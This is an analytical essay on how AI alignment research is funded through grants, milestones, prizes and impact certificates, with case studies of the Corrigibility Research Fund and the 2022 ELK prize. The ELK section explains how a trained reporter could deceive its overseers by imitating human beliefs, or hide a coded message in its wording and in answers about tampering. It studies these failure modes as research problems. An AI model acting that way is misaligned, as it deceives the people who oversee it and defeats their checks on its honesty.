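| Prove or refute the lemma, as written in the agreement, by month nine | A proof or a counterexample | The lemma may turn out to be trivial or irrelevant |
| Report each approach tried and why it failed, by month five | A written account | The funder must judge whether the effort was serious |

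Counting papers is the worst of these for a young theory. Nadia could meet the target with two modest variations on a known result without working on the definition the funder wanted. A milestone that accepts either a proof or a refutation of a specific statement by a set date is much better, because a referee can check the answer and Nadia has no reason to hide a counterexample. If she finds neither a proof nor a refutation, an account of her failed attempts gives the funder some evidence that she worked. Manso notes that funders should base part of a researcher's pay on what they can observe of the researcher's actions, even if it is only a noisy sign.

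An exit criterion should likewise distinguish a failed idea from a failed researcher. Suppose that in month five Nadia proves that no definition can satisfy all the conditions in her proposal. The project should probably end, but if her income ends with it, she would be better off keeping quiet and working on something minor until month nine. The funder could instead stop the project and pay her for another three months, which would cost $15,000 at her rate. Manso suggests severance pay for company managers for much the same reason. An impossibility proof is easier to check than a statement that an approach "did not work out", so this payment would not encourage researchers to do nothing.

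Even under a well-written milestone, a researcher can lose money by making a useful change of direction. In month four, Nadia might notice that her lemma is nearly trivial to prove on one reading of "blocking a correction" and false on the other. The interesting question is then which reading developers need, and answering it may take the rest of the year. Because the agreement still offers $20,000 for settling the lemma, she can prove the easy version and collect the money, or pursue the better question and risk losing it. The funder can agree to change the milestone, but then it has to judge a new research plan, this time with only Nadia's word that the old one is less valuable.

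A precise milestone also brings back some of the risk that a grant was supposed to remove. The last instalment of Nadia's grant is in effect a $20,000 bounty that only she can collect. If she has a 60% chance of settling the lemma, the instalment is worth $12,000 to her on average, but the work costs $20,000. By the ordinary entry condition, she would break even only if the funder offered about $33,300. Unlike an open bounty, this arrangement required the funder to choose her beforehand, and she can discuss partial results freely because no rival can claim the money first. Vaguer milestones would reduce her risk but require more judgement from the funder when each payment fell due.

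### How large grants work in practice

The Alignment Project is the closest large example of a milestone grant. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and later grew to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, and wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support conceptual approaches outside the leading AI companies. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The organisers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

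The Alignment Project assessed proposals extensively before funding them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants described the problem in up to 500 words, described their deliverables and timeline in up to another 500, and listed up to five pieces of relevant earlier work. Reviewers scored relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted applicant then spent several weeks improving the proposal with an assigned expert who was not on the assessment panel.

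The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pays recipients monthly in arrears, based on milestone reports, although the institute may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. At the end, staff check a final report against the agreed outcomes. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists papers, code and experiments among the acceptable deliverables, with no stated preference between theory and experiment. If a recipient cannot finish, a formal review may lead the funders to stop paying or ask for some of the money back, unless there are valid reasons. A theorist would want to know beforehand whether finding that the conjecture is false counts as a valid reason.

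The Alignment Project recommends projects of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months for those the UK AI Security Institute funds directly. These terms resemble the NIH's more than the Hughes institute's. Recipients get regular expert advice, which is in line with Manso's model, but they can't count on further support. The UK AI Security Institute first expected to open another round in summer 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely.

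Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, instead committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that does theoretical and experimental alignment research. Resolution began in June 2026 under the name Sequent, and Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported the grant in July. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and compute needs.

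The two conditions tie about a third of the money to whether Resolution can use it, and none of it to whether a theorem is true or a method works. This fits the plan in Resolution's launch announcement, which describes a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail". A milestone tied to one of those bets would give staff a reason to keep pursuing that bet after a better one appeared. Results will probably matter later, because Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several funders once it has demonstrated some success.

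Prizes could also hardly fund work on the scale of this grant. Resolution is hiring researchers at salaries well above the usual nonprofit level and buying large amounts of computing power. It could not commit to that spending on the chance of winning a prize unless an investor advanced the money, and the investor would then have to judge the organisation's prospects. The grant is nearly 600 times the total that the Alignment Research Center paid in its ELK contest, although much of it will go to experiments and computing.

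### Known people and the funder's outlook

The obvious objection to funding researchers in advance is that grants go to people the funder already knows or agrees with. The Alignment Project asked for a track record and warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of having delivered work in the field. Coefficient Giving decided on Resolution's $160 million within six weeks of the first conversation. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports approving a $10 million grant in 12 days to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman found an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

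Funders and the researchers they fund in advance can come from the same small circle. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that Resolution's founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment theory group. The institute's alignment team also advises recipients of the Alignment Project. Either decision may still have been right, since people with experience in a small field will often be the best candidates. But someone with an unusual idea and no connections would have had little chance of a similar grant.

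A track record is useful evidence when nobody can tell in advance which idea will work, and the Hughes results came from a funder that relied on it heavily. Funders who use track records need not limit themselves to people already in alignment. The Alignment Project's recipients include economists, mathematicians and the physicist Eva Silverstein, who is working on making the outcome of AI training more predictable. Many were new to alignment but already known in their own fields. The project also accepted independent researchers, and each funder in the coalition could score applications by its own criteria, which gave an unusual proposal more than one chance.

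Having several independent funders is the best protection against one funder's outlook, but the funders differ greatly in size. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million and SFF $20–40 million. A researcher whose idea seems unpromising to Coefficient Giving can apply elsewhere, but most of the money is out of reach. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for funding work by others, which adds another set of judges, though Coefficient Giving chose them.

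## The case for combining small grants with prizes for finished work

A funder can split the payment between a small grant that lets a researcher start and a retroactive prize, awarded once the funder can see how good the work is. The funder then risks less money on its guess about the researcher than it would with a full grant, and the researcher doesn't have to risk as much of their savings as they would if they were working for a prize alone.

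With $80,000 in savings and an even chance of success in a year that costs $60,000, Nadia would try only for a prize of $300,000. A grant of g reduces her own stake, and the entry condition becomes

(W − c + g) × (W − c + g + V) ≥ W².

With a $20,000 grant, a prize of $120,000 is enough. If she is the only applicant, the funder spends $80,000 on average instead of $150,000. But some people will take a grant and make no serious attempt, and the funder can't always tell who they are. The table gives the funder's average spending per serious attempt, assuming that nobody else wins the prize.

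| Grant | Prize needed | Cost if every recipient is serious | Cost if half are | Cost if one in five is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| $20,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| $40,000 | $46,700 | $63,300 | $103,300 | $223,300 |
| $60,000 | None | $60,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |

Combining a small grant with a prize is cheapest for a funder who picks well about half the time, which might describe someone who knows the field but not the applicants. A funder who always picks well should pay the whole cost in advance, and one who picks badly four times in five should offer only a prize.

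A retroactive prize also suits work that nobody can specify beforehand. *AI Safety Prizes*, an online proposal, argues that a solution to an alignment problem probably can't be described in enough detail for a technical prize, and suggests regular awards for the best papers. It discusses a single prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, but recommends smaller awards because progress will probably come in many steps.

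### How an impact certificate works

A small grant may run out before the work is finished. The researcher can then cover the remaining costs by selling an impact certificate, which gives the buyer a share of any future prize.

Suppose a foundation offers a $200,000 prize for a good definition of corrigibility. Nadia has spent a $20,000 grant on four months of work and has a draft, but she needs $40,000 for the remaining eight months. An investor reads the draft and gives her a 25% chance of winning. Her claim to the prize is then worth $50,000 on average, so the investor can pay her $40,000 for 80% of it and break even on average. If she wins, the investor receives $160,000 and she receives $40,000. If she doesn't, the investor loses the $40,000 and she still has her savings.

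In general, an investor should pay at most s × q × V for a share s of a prize worth V, where q is the probability of winning it. An investor who wanted an average return of 20% would ask for 96% of Nadia's prize, which would leave her with only $8,000 if she won.

Investors can also sell their shares. If Nadia's definition handles a difficult case in month eight and informed people now put her chances at 50%, the 80% share is worth $80,000. The foundation learns roughly as much from the higher price as it would from a milestone report, without anyone having to write the milestone in advance.

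*Toward Impact Markets*, a proposal for trading such certificates, makes foundations the final buyers. They announce what kind of work they want and usually buy it only once little risk of failure remains, while anyone may speculate earlier. Protocol Labs, the company behind the Filecoin data-storage network, proposed a similar instrument, hypercerts, to fund public goods.

An investor who misjudges the work loses money, and a researcher with an unusual idea has to persuade only one investor. But investors must predict the foundation's taste as well as the quality of the work, so they may back whatever the foundation already likes.

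Certificates also reward gambling, because an investor can't lose more than the purchase price. Suppose a project is equally likely to do $200,000 worth of good or $400,000 worth of harm. On average it does $100,000 of harm, but if the foundation pays $200,000 for the good outcome, an investor should be willing to put in up to $100,000. The foundation could refuse to reward projects that looked reckless at the start, but it would then have to work out what a sensible person would have expected before the project began, which is the same kind of judgement grantmakers make in advance.

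People disagree about whether corrigibility research is such a gamble. One commenter on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* thought that public work on this research does more harm than good, because nobody knows how to stop whoever controls an obedient AI system from using it to seize power. A funder who agreed would not pay for even the best definition.

Harms would like researchers and investors to try something like impact certificates, but the Corrigibility Research Fund's prizes are too small to support much of this. Hudson's award was $14,000. A 25% chance of winning that amount is worth $3,500 to an investor, which would pay for about three weeks of Nadia's time.

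### The Corrigibility Research Fund's grants

The fund is a useful test of the combined approach because one person, Harms, ran both the grants and the prizes. Harms is an unpaid volunteer who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The fund began when Peter McCluskey, a longtime donor to alignment research, discussed corrigibility with Harms at a conference. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, houses the fund and has the final say on payments. The plan for 2026 was to give away at least $200,000, about half in grants and half in retroactive prizes. Harms hoped grants would get projects started and prizes would support them more fully once they had proved good.

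The first grant round closed on 23 August. Harms received over 100 applications for about $2.5 million in total, and awarded $132,000 to eight applicants. The smallest grant, $1,500, funded a physician's pilot study of AI systems that override people's decisions for their own good. The largest, $35,000, funded a test of how corrigible AI models are and an attempt to train one to be more corrigible.

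Harms read every application and at first thought about 75% were not promising, 15% promising and 10% very promising. He then gave 93 of them to separate sessions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, along with a draft of his criteria. In about a fifth of these cases, his assessment and Claude's differed on whether the application was promising at all. He reread those applications and usually adopted Claude's assessment. He also held video calls with a handful of finalists he was unsure about. He made the final choices based on his overall impression of each candidate, without a scoring formula.

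The agreement between Harms and the model proves little, since someone who rejected every application would have agreed with his first impressions about as often. His changes of mind are more informative. After reading the model's objections, he dropped about 9% of all applications, roughly a third of those he had initially liked. He may have been wrong either time, but his first impressions were clearly not very stable, even though he is an expert in the subject.

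Harms spent much of his effort deciding whom to believe. He expected many applicants to lie outright, and thought that publishing his views had made it easier for people to tell him what he wanted to hear. He was particularly suspicious of applicants who mentioned his theory of corrigibility but seemed to know it only superficially, since an AI agent might have supplied the reference. He also marked applications down for text that was obviously AI-written. He recognised that this could hurt talented outsiders who didn't know how to write a convincing proposal, but he saw no way to avoid it.

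The model still rated two applicants as promising after Harms pressed it to be less charitable. Both were academics with proven records, but Harms thought they had cited his work superficially and AI had written much of their applications, so he rejected them. A finished proof would have made this decision much easier, because a referee can check a proof without knowing whether its author is sincere.

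The grants were also meant to draw people into alignment, which a prize for a paper can't easily do. Harms thought that persuading someone to work on alignment instead of making AI systems more powerful could matter far more than the project he was paying for. He therefore had to guess what applicants would do with their careers, and he looked for people who already seemed eager to move into the field. Applicants also got advice that a researcher working alone towards a retroactive prize doesn't get. Several eventual recipients sent Harms much better proposals after he more or less turned down their early ones.

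### What the prizes rewarded

Harms gave four reasons for relying so heavily on prizes:

- They reward work that has actually happened, so its quality is easier to see.
- They sometimes buy more research per dollar than grants, because many people think about the subject in the hope of winning.
- Researchers can be rewarded without writing an application.
- Public awards bring attention to good ideas and the people behind them.

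The saving on applications is modest. If 100 applicants each spent four hours on a proposal, their time was worth $12,000 at Nadia's rate of about $30 an hour, or 9% of the money the grant round gave out. AI Alignment Awards had to read 118 submissions in its 2022–23 contest, whereas Harms could look for prizewinning papers himself and accept suggestions by email.

He gave out $27,000 in July and $48,000 at the end of September, and planned at least $60,000 more for mid-December. About two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams shared the first $75,000, or around $6,000 per team.

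The award to Hudson shows that a judge of finished work can check it directly. Hudson describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one without making the AI system perform worse. The system predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent updates without effort, and chooses its actions by those predictions. It then has no reason to put effort into preventing an update, since its predictions already assume that none is needed. Harms could read the construction and look for mistakes. If Hudson had applied for a grant two years earlier, a funder would have had to guess whether anyone could find such a construction.

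Harms still had to decide how much the result mattered. For theoretical work, this can take years to judge, because the value of a definition becomes clear as other people build on it. A prize paid within a year of publication is partly a forecast. Harms made excellent work eligible to win more than once, including in later years, so the fund can pay more for a paper it undervalued, though it doesn't take back the prize if a paper turns out to be less important than it looked.

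Harms also had to compare papers with no common measure. He described the September awards as more "ad-hoc" than he would have liked and as the view of one person balancing many considerations. He told readers not to take the size of each prize too seriously and asked them to suggest a better process.

Some of those considerations concerned the researchers. Harms passed over Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and several other major contributors because he preferred to spend a small budget on less established people who were clearly working on corrigibility now. He had also ruled out awards to his colleagues at MIRI to avoid conflicts of interest. Both choices are defensible, but they mean that the prizes did not depend only on the quality of the work. A funder who wants a prize to encourage future research has to consider whom it would encourage, much as a grantmaker does.

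Hudson is so far the clearest case of one researcher receiving both a grant and a prize. Besides the prize, Harms gave a $20,000 grant to Principled Agents, Hudson's new research group, partly to signal confidence that might attract larger funders. The finished paper came first, the reverse of the order Harms had described, and served as evidence for the grant, as a track record does in ordinary academic funding. The first-round grantees began too late to have finished work ready for a September prize, and Harms did not expect all of them to have results before 2027. The fund has therefore not yet shown whether a small grant followed by a prize works better than either alone.

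### How the fund's scope chose a direction

The fund's stated scope is broad and includes formal models and impossibility proofs. Applicants don't have to agree with Harms about what corrigibility is. But according to the announcement, the fund was unlikely to support theory too esoteric to interest someone like Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk. It was also unlikely to support work that could not be combined with the main current techniques, such as machine learning with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

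This is an advance judgement about whole research programmes. Much of agent foundations studies idealised agents that nobody knows how to build with current methods, on the theory that researchers should understand the simple case first. A theorist who works this way could conclude from the announcement that even a correct and original theorem might not win anything, so the rule affects the choice of research before any work is finished. Harms sensibly wanted the fund to influence the systems that companies actually build, and he pointed out that other funders might still support such ideas.

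The grants favoured Harms's own programme more heavily. His theory, "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST), is that developers should train an AI system to be corrigible and give it no other goal. Introducing an October 2025 interview with Harms for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Wiblin wrote that essentially nobody had tested the theory in practice and that Harms was looking for collaborators who would. Two listeners who contacted Harms afterwards received grants to test it. Including the money for Wang and Liu's attempt to formalize the theory, projects directly about CAST received $58,000, or 44% of the total.

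That share is unsurprising, since people who like a theory are more likely to apply to its author for money. Harms also funded researchers who disagreed with him, including Hudson, and worried about groupthink. But a better researcher with a rival account of corrigibility might reasonably have expected more difficulty getting a grant, without being able to know how much more.

The same problem affects the grading of finished definitions. *Corrigibility Should Be an AI's Only Goal*, a sympathetic review of CAST, notes that people who try to describe corrigibility come up with various concepts, many of which look unlikely to work. Harms himself wrote an equation that defines corrigibility as the empowerment of the people in charge multiplied by low impact on the world, and decided it was close to what he meant but still wrong. He would have to judge Nadia's definition against an idea he has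 not managed to write down.

### Whether researchers expect another prize

Hudson's paper appeared before the fund existed, so the chance of winning its retroactive prize can't have influenced the research. The award may help Hudson continue, and it may encourage other people, but only if they expect similar prizes in future. Harms wrote in September that he hoped the prizes would become "regular, predictable, and large" if the fund continued.

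Researchers have good reason to doubt such promises. In 2022, Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform the Future Fund's main assumptions about AI. The money came from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt while people were still working on their entries. After resigning, Beckstead added that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Those researchers at least had a published offer with stated amounts, whereas someone hoping for a retroactive prize in 2028 usually has only the funder's past behaviour to go on. The Corrigibility Research Fund has also stated that its future is not guaranteed.

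Suppose Nadia thinks she has a 50% chance of writing a good paper, a 60% chance that the fund will still be paying when she finishes, and a 70% chance that Harms will notice the paper and like it. That gives her a 21% chance of a prize. A $14,000 prize would therefore add $2,940 to the value of her year, or about two and a half weeks' pay. If she were certain that the fund would last, the prize would still add only about a month's pay. If the prize were also raised to $100,000, it would add seven months' pay, so the increase in size would matter more to her than the certainty and might well change what she chose to work on.

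Rewarding the best work, even if some of it would have happened anyway, is simpler than rewarding only work that the prize caused. To do the latter, the judge would have to know what each researcher would otherwise have done, and authors would have a reason to hide how early they had started. Under the simpler rule, the first few awards mostly build a reputation for paying. Harms partly intended the July prizes to build interest in the fund. Whether the $75,000 was well spent on that will depend on what researchers start in 2027, and even then the effect of the prizes will be hard to separate from that of the grants and the publicity.

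A donor could make the promise more believable by giving several years of prize money to an independent organisation and fixing the award dates in advance. But the donor would then be relying on corrigibility still being worth studying years later, and would find it harder to move the money if a better line of research appeared.

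## Whether a proposal can be judged without judging the programme: the 2022 ELK prize

Harms had no common measure for comparing papers on corrigibility. In early 2022 ARC tried to create one for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Any entry would win if ARC could not break it with objections ARC had already published, so someone unknown could win with a good enough idea.

### The diamond and the camera

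*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem through an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's locks and traps in ways too complicated for the owners to follow, and a camera shows them the room. The core of the system is a **predictor**, which uses the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The owners rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system takes the actions whose predicted footage scores best.

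The owners are rating a picture of the diamond, and some actions would lose the diamond without changing the picture. For example, the system might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows it still in place. The predictor must represent the screen somewhere in its internal calculations, or it would wrongly predict an empty pedestal. Information that a model uses to make predictions but does not output is called its latent knowledge.

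To get this information, the developers add a **reporter**, a second part of the model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about the room. They train it on easy cases, where people can tell from the footage what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly in hard ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A **direct translator** converts what the predictor represents about the world into human terms. A **human simulator** works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

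| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

The developers can train on the first two cases but not the third, because they would label it wrongly. If they include it by mistake, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator, because the simulator reproduces their error.

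ARC works on this problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible world in which the method would produce a human simulator. The builder might suggest penalising complicated reporters, because imitating a person's chain of reasoning sounds harder than looking up where the diamond is. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blogger's guide to the problem, explains the breaker's reply. Suppose the predictor represents the world atom by atom. A direct translator then has to find the diamond among vast numbers of atoms. That may be more complicated than imitating a person, in which case the penalty would favour the human simulator.

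The breaker needs only one such world, however unlikely, as long as it is logically and physically possible. Christiano and colleagues insisted on this worst-case standard because they feared a method that works for AI systems of human ability could soon fail, before anyone had time to replace it. They also thought the standard would speed up research, since people can analyse a simple imaginary world in an afternoon without waiting for experiments.

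The breaker's counterexample must also be one where the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and has the information to answer correctly. A reporter that calls a glass replica the original diamond, even though the predictor has represented the swap, meets these conditions. A dispute over whether a chipped diamond is "still there" fails because neither answer is clearly wrong.

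### The counterexample test

The Alignment Research Center summarised its existing counterexamples for the contest as nine features of a possible world. In such a world, translating between the predictor's concepts and human ones can be arbitrarily complicated, and tampering can be so thorough that no later inspection would reveal it. An entry had to work in a world with all nine features, or show that some were impossible or contradicted each other.

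Any entry that met this standard would win $5,000. ARC reserved $50,000 for a proposal that it had not already considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for promising ideas it already knew, and for entries that contributed new counterexamples or clarified the problem.

The prize differed from a bounty in several ways. Entrants did not have to solve ELK, and ARC expected to break even the winning proposals. Several people could win with the same idea. The requirements could also rise during the contest, because later entries had to survive any new counterexamples ARC published. ARC had already added some counterexamples when it gave retroactive prizes totalling $11,000 to four people for earlier proposals.

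Entrants could also email ARC an outline and, if ARC had time, learn whether they were on the right track. This made the contest somewhat like a grant with an expert adviser and reduced the risk that entrants would spend weeks on an idea ARC already knew how to break.

### One idea from proposal to defeat

Many entrants began by noting that a direct translator's answers depend on what happens in the vault, whereas a human simulator's depend only on what the camera shows. If two events would produce identical footage, only the direct translator can give a different answer for each. The developers could therefore reward a reporter whose answers vary more.

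A human simulator can get this reward by guessing. It can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the footage, then answer as if that story were true. Its answers then vary widely without reporting what actually happened in the vault. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so it gave the best proposals of this type only an honourable mention.

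The next step is to reward variation only when it is useful. The developers train a second AI system to perform some task using the reporter's answers, most commonly guessing the predictor's internal state. The better the second system does, the higher the reporter's reward. True statements about the room should help with this task much more than random ones, provided the second system has too little computing power to reconstruct the predictor's state from the random ones.

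But a reporter could also help the second system by sending it a hidden code. Suppose the reporter can say in 16 different ways that the diamond is on the pedestal. Its choice of wording can then carry four bits of information, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A person reading the answers would notice nothing odd.

The reporter can also put a code into its answers to questions that people cannot check. For example, suppose 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions each have the true answer "no" nine times in ten. A truthful answer carries only about 0.47 bits on average, because the second system could usually have guessed it, so all 20 carry about 9.4. A reporter that ignores the truth can choose each answer freely and send 20 bits. The reward would then favour the code over the truth.

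The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that channels like these are essentially always available. A simple code could therefore break the proposal without any substantial new assumption about the world. The organisers gave entries with this weakness an honourable mention worth $1,000.

Better entries repaired the weakness. Some would remove differences in wording or restrict the reporter to a few possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". Others would require its answers to be consistent, so it could not answer both that the thief left through the skylight and that the skylight stayed shut. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible combinations of answers, but perhaps only a thousand are consistent with each other and with the footage. A code would have to use those thousand combinations, and finding them could take more computation than translating truthfully.

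To break the repaired version, ARC had to imagine a world where coherent stories are easy to find and vary. The reporter could simply use facts about the far side of the moon, since nothing in the vault would contradict what it said about them. The developers could exclude such irrelevant questions, but tampering creates the same freedom within the vault, because footage that might be fake rules out very little about what really happened. The reporter could then use its answer to "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" as part of the code, although that is the question the developers most need answered truthfully.

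ARC considered this a substantial further assumption, because a reporter might not always be able to hide a code in this way. Entries that forced ARC to make the assumption therefore won at least $5,000.

Both versions eventually failed. Their awards differed by at least $4,000 because ARC thought the first counterexample assumed almost nothing and the second assumed something significant. No proof could settle whether ARC was right, but this was a much narrower judgement than forecasting whether someone's research would succeed, and an entrant who disagreed had a specific counterexample to argue against.

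### Close calls

Sam Marks, whose $20,000 was the largest award to one person in the first round, proposed a different test. In a series of hypothetical thefts, a screen rises in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter of a second, until it rises between two frames and the camera misses the movement. The last theft in which the camera records the screen rising and the first in which it doesn't are almost identical, so a direct translator would give almost the same answers for both. A human simulator's answer would switch suddenly from the diamond being gone to the diamond being safe. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly.

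The difficulty is measuring how much the world has changed. The obvious method is to compare the predictor's internal states, but a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the stored text but may reverse its meaning. A direct translator's answers would then change sharply after a small change in the text, so the penalty might favour the human simulator.

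Other cases were less clear. Several people suggested penalising reporters that read too many parts of the predictor's calculations. This fails if the reporter can choose which parts to read and needs fewer of them to work out what a person will believe than to work out the truth. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already published an objection with the same structure to an earlier proposal, although it was technically a different counterexample. ARC admitted that it was "a little bit ambiguous" whether such entries should win. Most of them contained other ideas that needed a more complicated counterexample, so ARC mostly did not have to decide.

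Another family of entries would compress the predictor's state before the reporter saw it, keeping enough information to answer questions truthfully but too little to predict what a person would believe. In ARC's counterexample, the compression method simulates a person and stores only that person's beliefs. ARC was not sure that any computer could do this efficiently, and the simplest version would have to go through every possible world. The breaker could therefore win a round with a scenario that might be infeasible. This may be reasonable when the goal is a method that cannot fail, but the result then depends on how much doubt about feasibility the judges will accept.

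### Results and prize money

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, but none of $50,000, and gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The awards totalled $274,000, and the main prizes averaged about $7,800.

The first round covered entries received before 14 January. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned another $15,000, but he could not accept a prize because he sat on ARC's board.

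The first round therefore paid about $2,300 per proposal, and the rest of the contest roughly $1,200. The early entrants may have been better, or later ones may have faced more counterexamples. ARC acknowledged that its standards had been slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest and that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls". It expected that it had made plenty of mistakes but had no time to correct them, and it warned people not to treat the lack of a prize as a consistent sign that a proposal was bad.

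David Dalrymple received a $5,000 retroactive prize, but estimated that the idea would have been only half as likely without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. Dalrymple divided the credit using the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined the work. Viteri's comment adds nothing if Viteri comes first, but raises the chance of success from 50% to 100% if Dalrymple does, so its average contribution is 25%. Dalrymple therefore asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to give Viteri a quarter of the prize, or $1,250, and believed that it did, according to a comment on ARC's announcement.

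Most contests can't depend on this kind of generosity. ARC could see who had submitted the idea but not how Dalrymple had arrived at it. In a field where people develop ideas together in online comments, a prize for the finished proposal can easily leave out someone who made it possible.

### What ARC had already decided

The counterexample test measured how well an entry performed in ARC's game. Before anyone entered, ARC had decided that ELK was an important problem, that people should try to solve it in the worst case, and that its list of counterexamples described the right obstacles. These are judgements about a research programme, much like those a grantmaker makes.

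A discussion below the Alignment Research Center's contest rules shows how these choices affected entrants. One person suggested rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people could recognise, such as diamonds and thieves, which would make the reporter's job easy. People from the project replied that this could make the predictor worse, because the most efficient way of predicting the world may use concepts people can't understand. A developer who did not impose the restriction would then have a more capable system.

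The entrant objected that every proposal makes an AI system more expensive in some way, so this argument might rule out all of them. The reply was that an entry could make the reporter more expensive but could not change how developers trained the predictor. If training the reporter costs 10% as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost adds only 10% of the predictor's cost. Changing the predictor's concepts might reduce its abilities by much more.

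This restriction makes sense if developers would abandon any safety method that made their systems less competitive. But according to one of the replies, the suggestion might still work in practice if the loss of performance were small and developers agreed to accept it. The entry failed partly because of an assumption about how companies and governments would behave, and people who understand the mathematics equally well can disagree about that assumption.

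The worst-case standard also excludes some potentially valuable work. A method that produces an honest reporter in nine out of ten plausible worlds fails once the breaker describes the tenth. A funder who expected powerful AI systems soon might prefer that method to a more ambitious one that has not been implemented.

Some researchers doubted the whole approach. Astral Codex Ten quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expected AI systems to become much more capable quite suddenly and to develop new concepts in the process. A reporter trained on the earlier concepts might then fail when developers needed it most. One that kept up would have to be very capable itself, and developers would again need a way to keep it honest. Someone who agreed with Soares would have given the contest little credit even if an entry had survived every listed counterexample.

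ARC's own researchers were also uncertain about the programme. In April 2022, shortly after the contest, Mark Xu put the chance of fully solving ELK in the worst case at perhaps one in three. He thought ARC had mostly ruled out an easy solution but had found no fundamental obstacle. A funder deciding whether to pay for this research would have needed a similar estimate. The contest let ARC compare proposals without such an estimate, but only after ARC had chosen to work on ELK.

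Even so, the test gave ARC a better reason for rejecting an entry than a grantmaker usually has for rejecting an application. ARC's published counterexamples covered about 90% of the submissions, so most unsuccessful entrants could find out how their idea failed and try to repair it, which a rejection based on a weak track record does not allow.

### Familiar ideas and new people

Several perspectives, tricks and counterexamples were new to ARC, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. Its list of winning approaches names 29 entrants or teams, counting people once for each approach. Sixteen of them, including Karnofsky, proposed training the reporter to be useful to another AI system. If the 15 besides Karnofsky each received at least the minimum prize, ARC paid $75,000 or more for variations on one idea. One counterexample could defeat a whole family of entries, so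 the 197 entries were far from independent.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had aims besides new research, so this was not necessarily a poor result. ARC said in its rules that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and that it would reward familiar ideas as well as new ones. Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find potential researchers for ARC, which then consisted only of Christiano and Xu.

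An ARC employee commented that an entry could indicate whether someone suited alignment research. Someone with a technical degree but no background in alignment would be a fairly good fit if they could produce a decent proposal in about thirty hours, split evenly between studying the report, resolving their confusion and developing the proposal. An experienced alignment researcher might need less than an hour. The employee added that people who failed this test might still be good researchers.

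ARC used the contest partly to judge people, which its rules seemed to avoid. It judged them after seeing a sample of their work, which is better evidence than a research plan or a recommendation. Karnofsky had almost no formal technical education, but produced proposals good enough for $15,000 after 20 to 30 hours. A grantmaker choosing theorists by their qualifications would probably not have chosen him.

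The short time commitment also made the prizes large enough to attract people. Cotra, who had helped write the ELK report, guessed that a newcomer with her background could read it and develop an entry in about 20 hours, with an even chance of winning $5,000. The expected prize would be $2,500, for work that would cost Nadia $600. Cotra had an unusual advantage because she often discussed alignment with Christiano, but Nadia would need only a 12% chance to break even.

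ARC does not seem to have obtained much more labour than it paid for. If 25 hours was typical, the 197 entries took about 4,900 hours, which would cost roughly $148,000 at Nadia's rate, a little over half the prize money. The total would be higher if it included people who read the report without entering, or the higher rates many entrants could earn. Teams competing for the X Prize, by contrast, spent ten times the prize's value.

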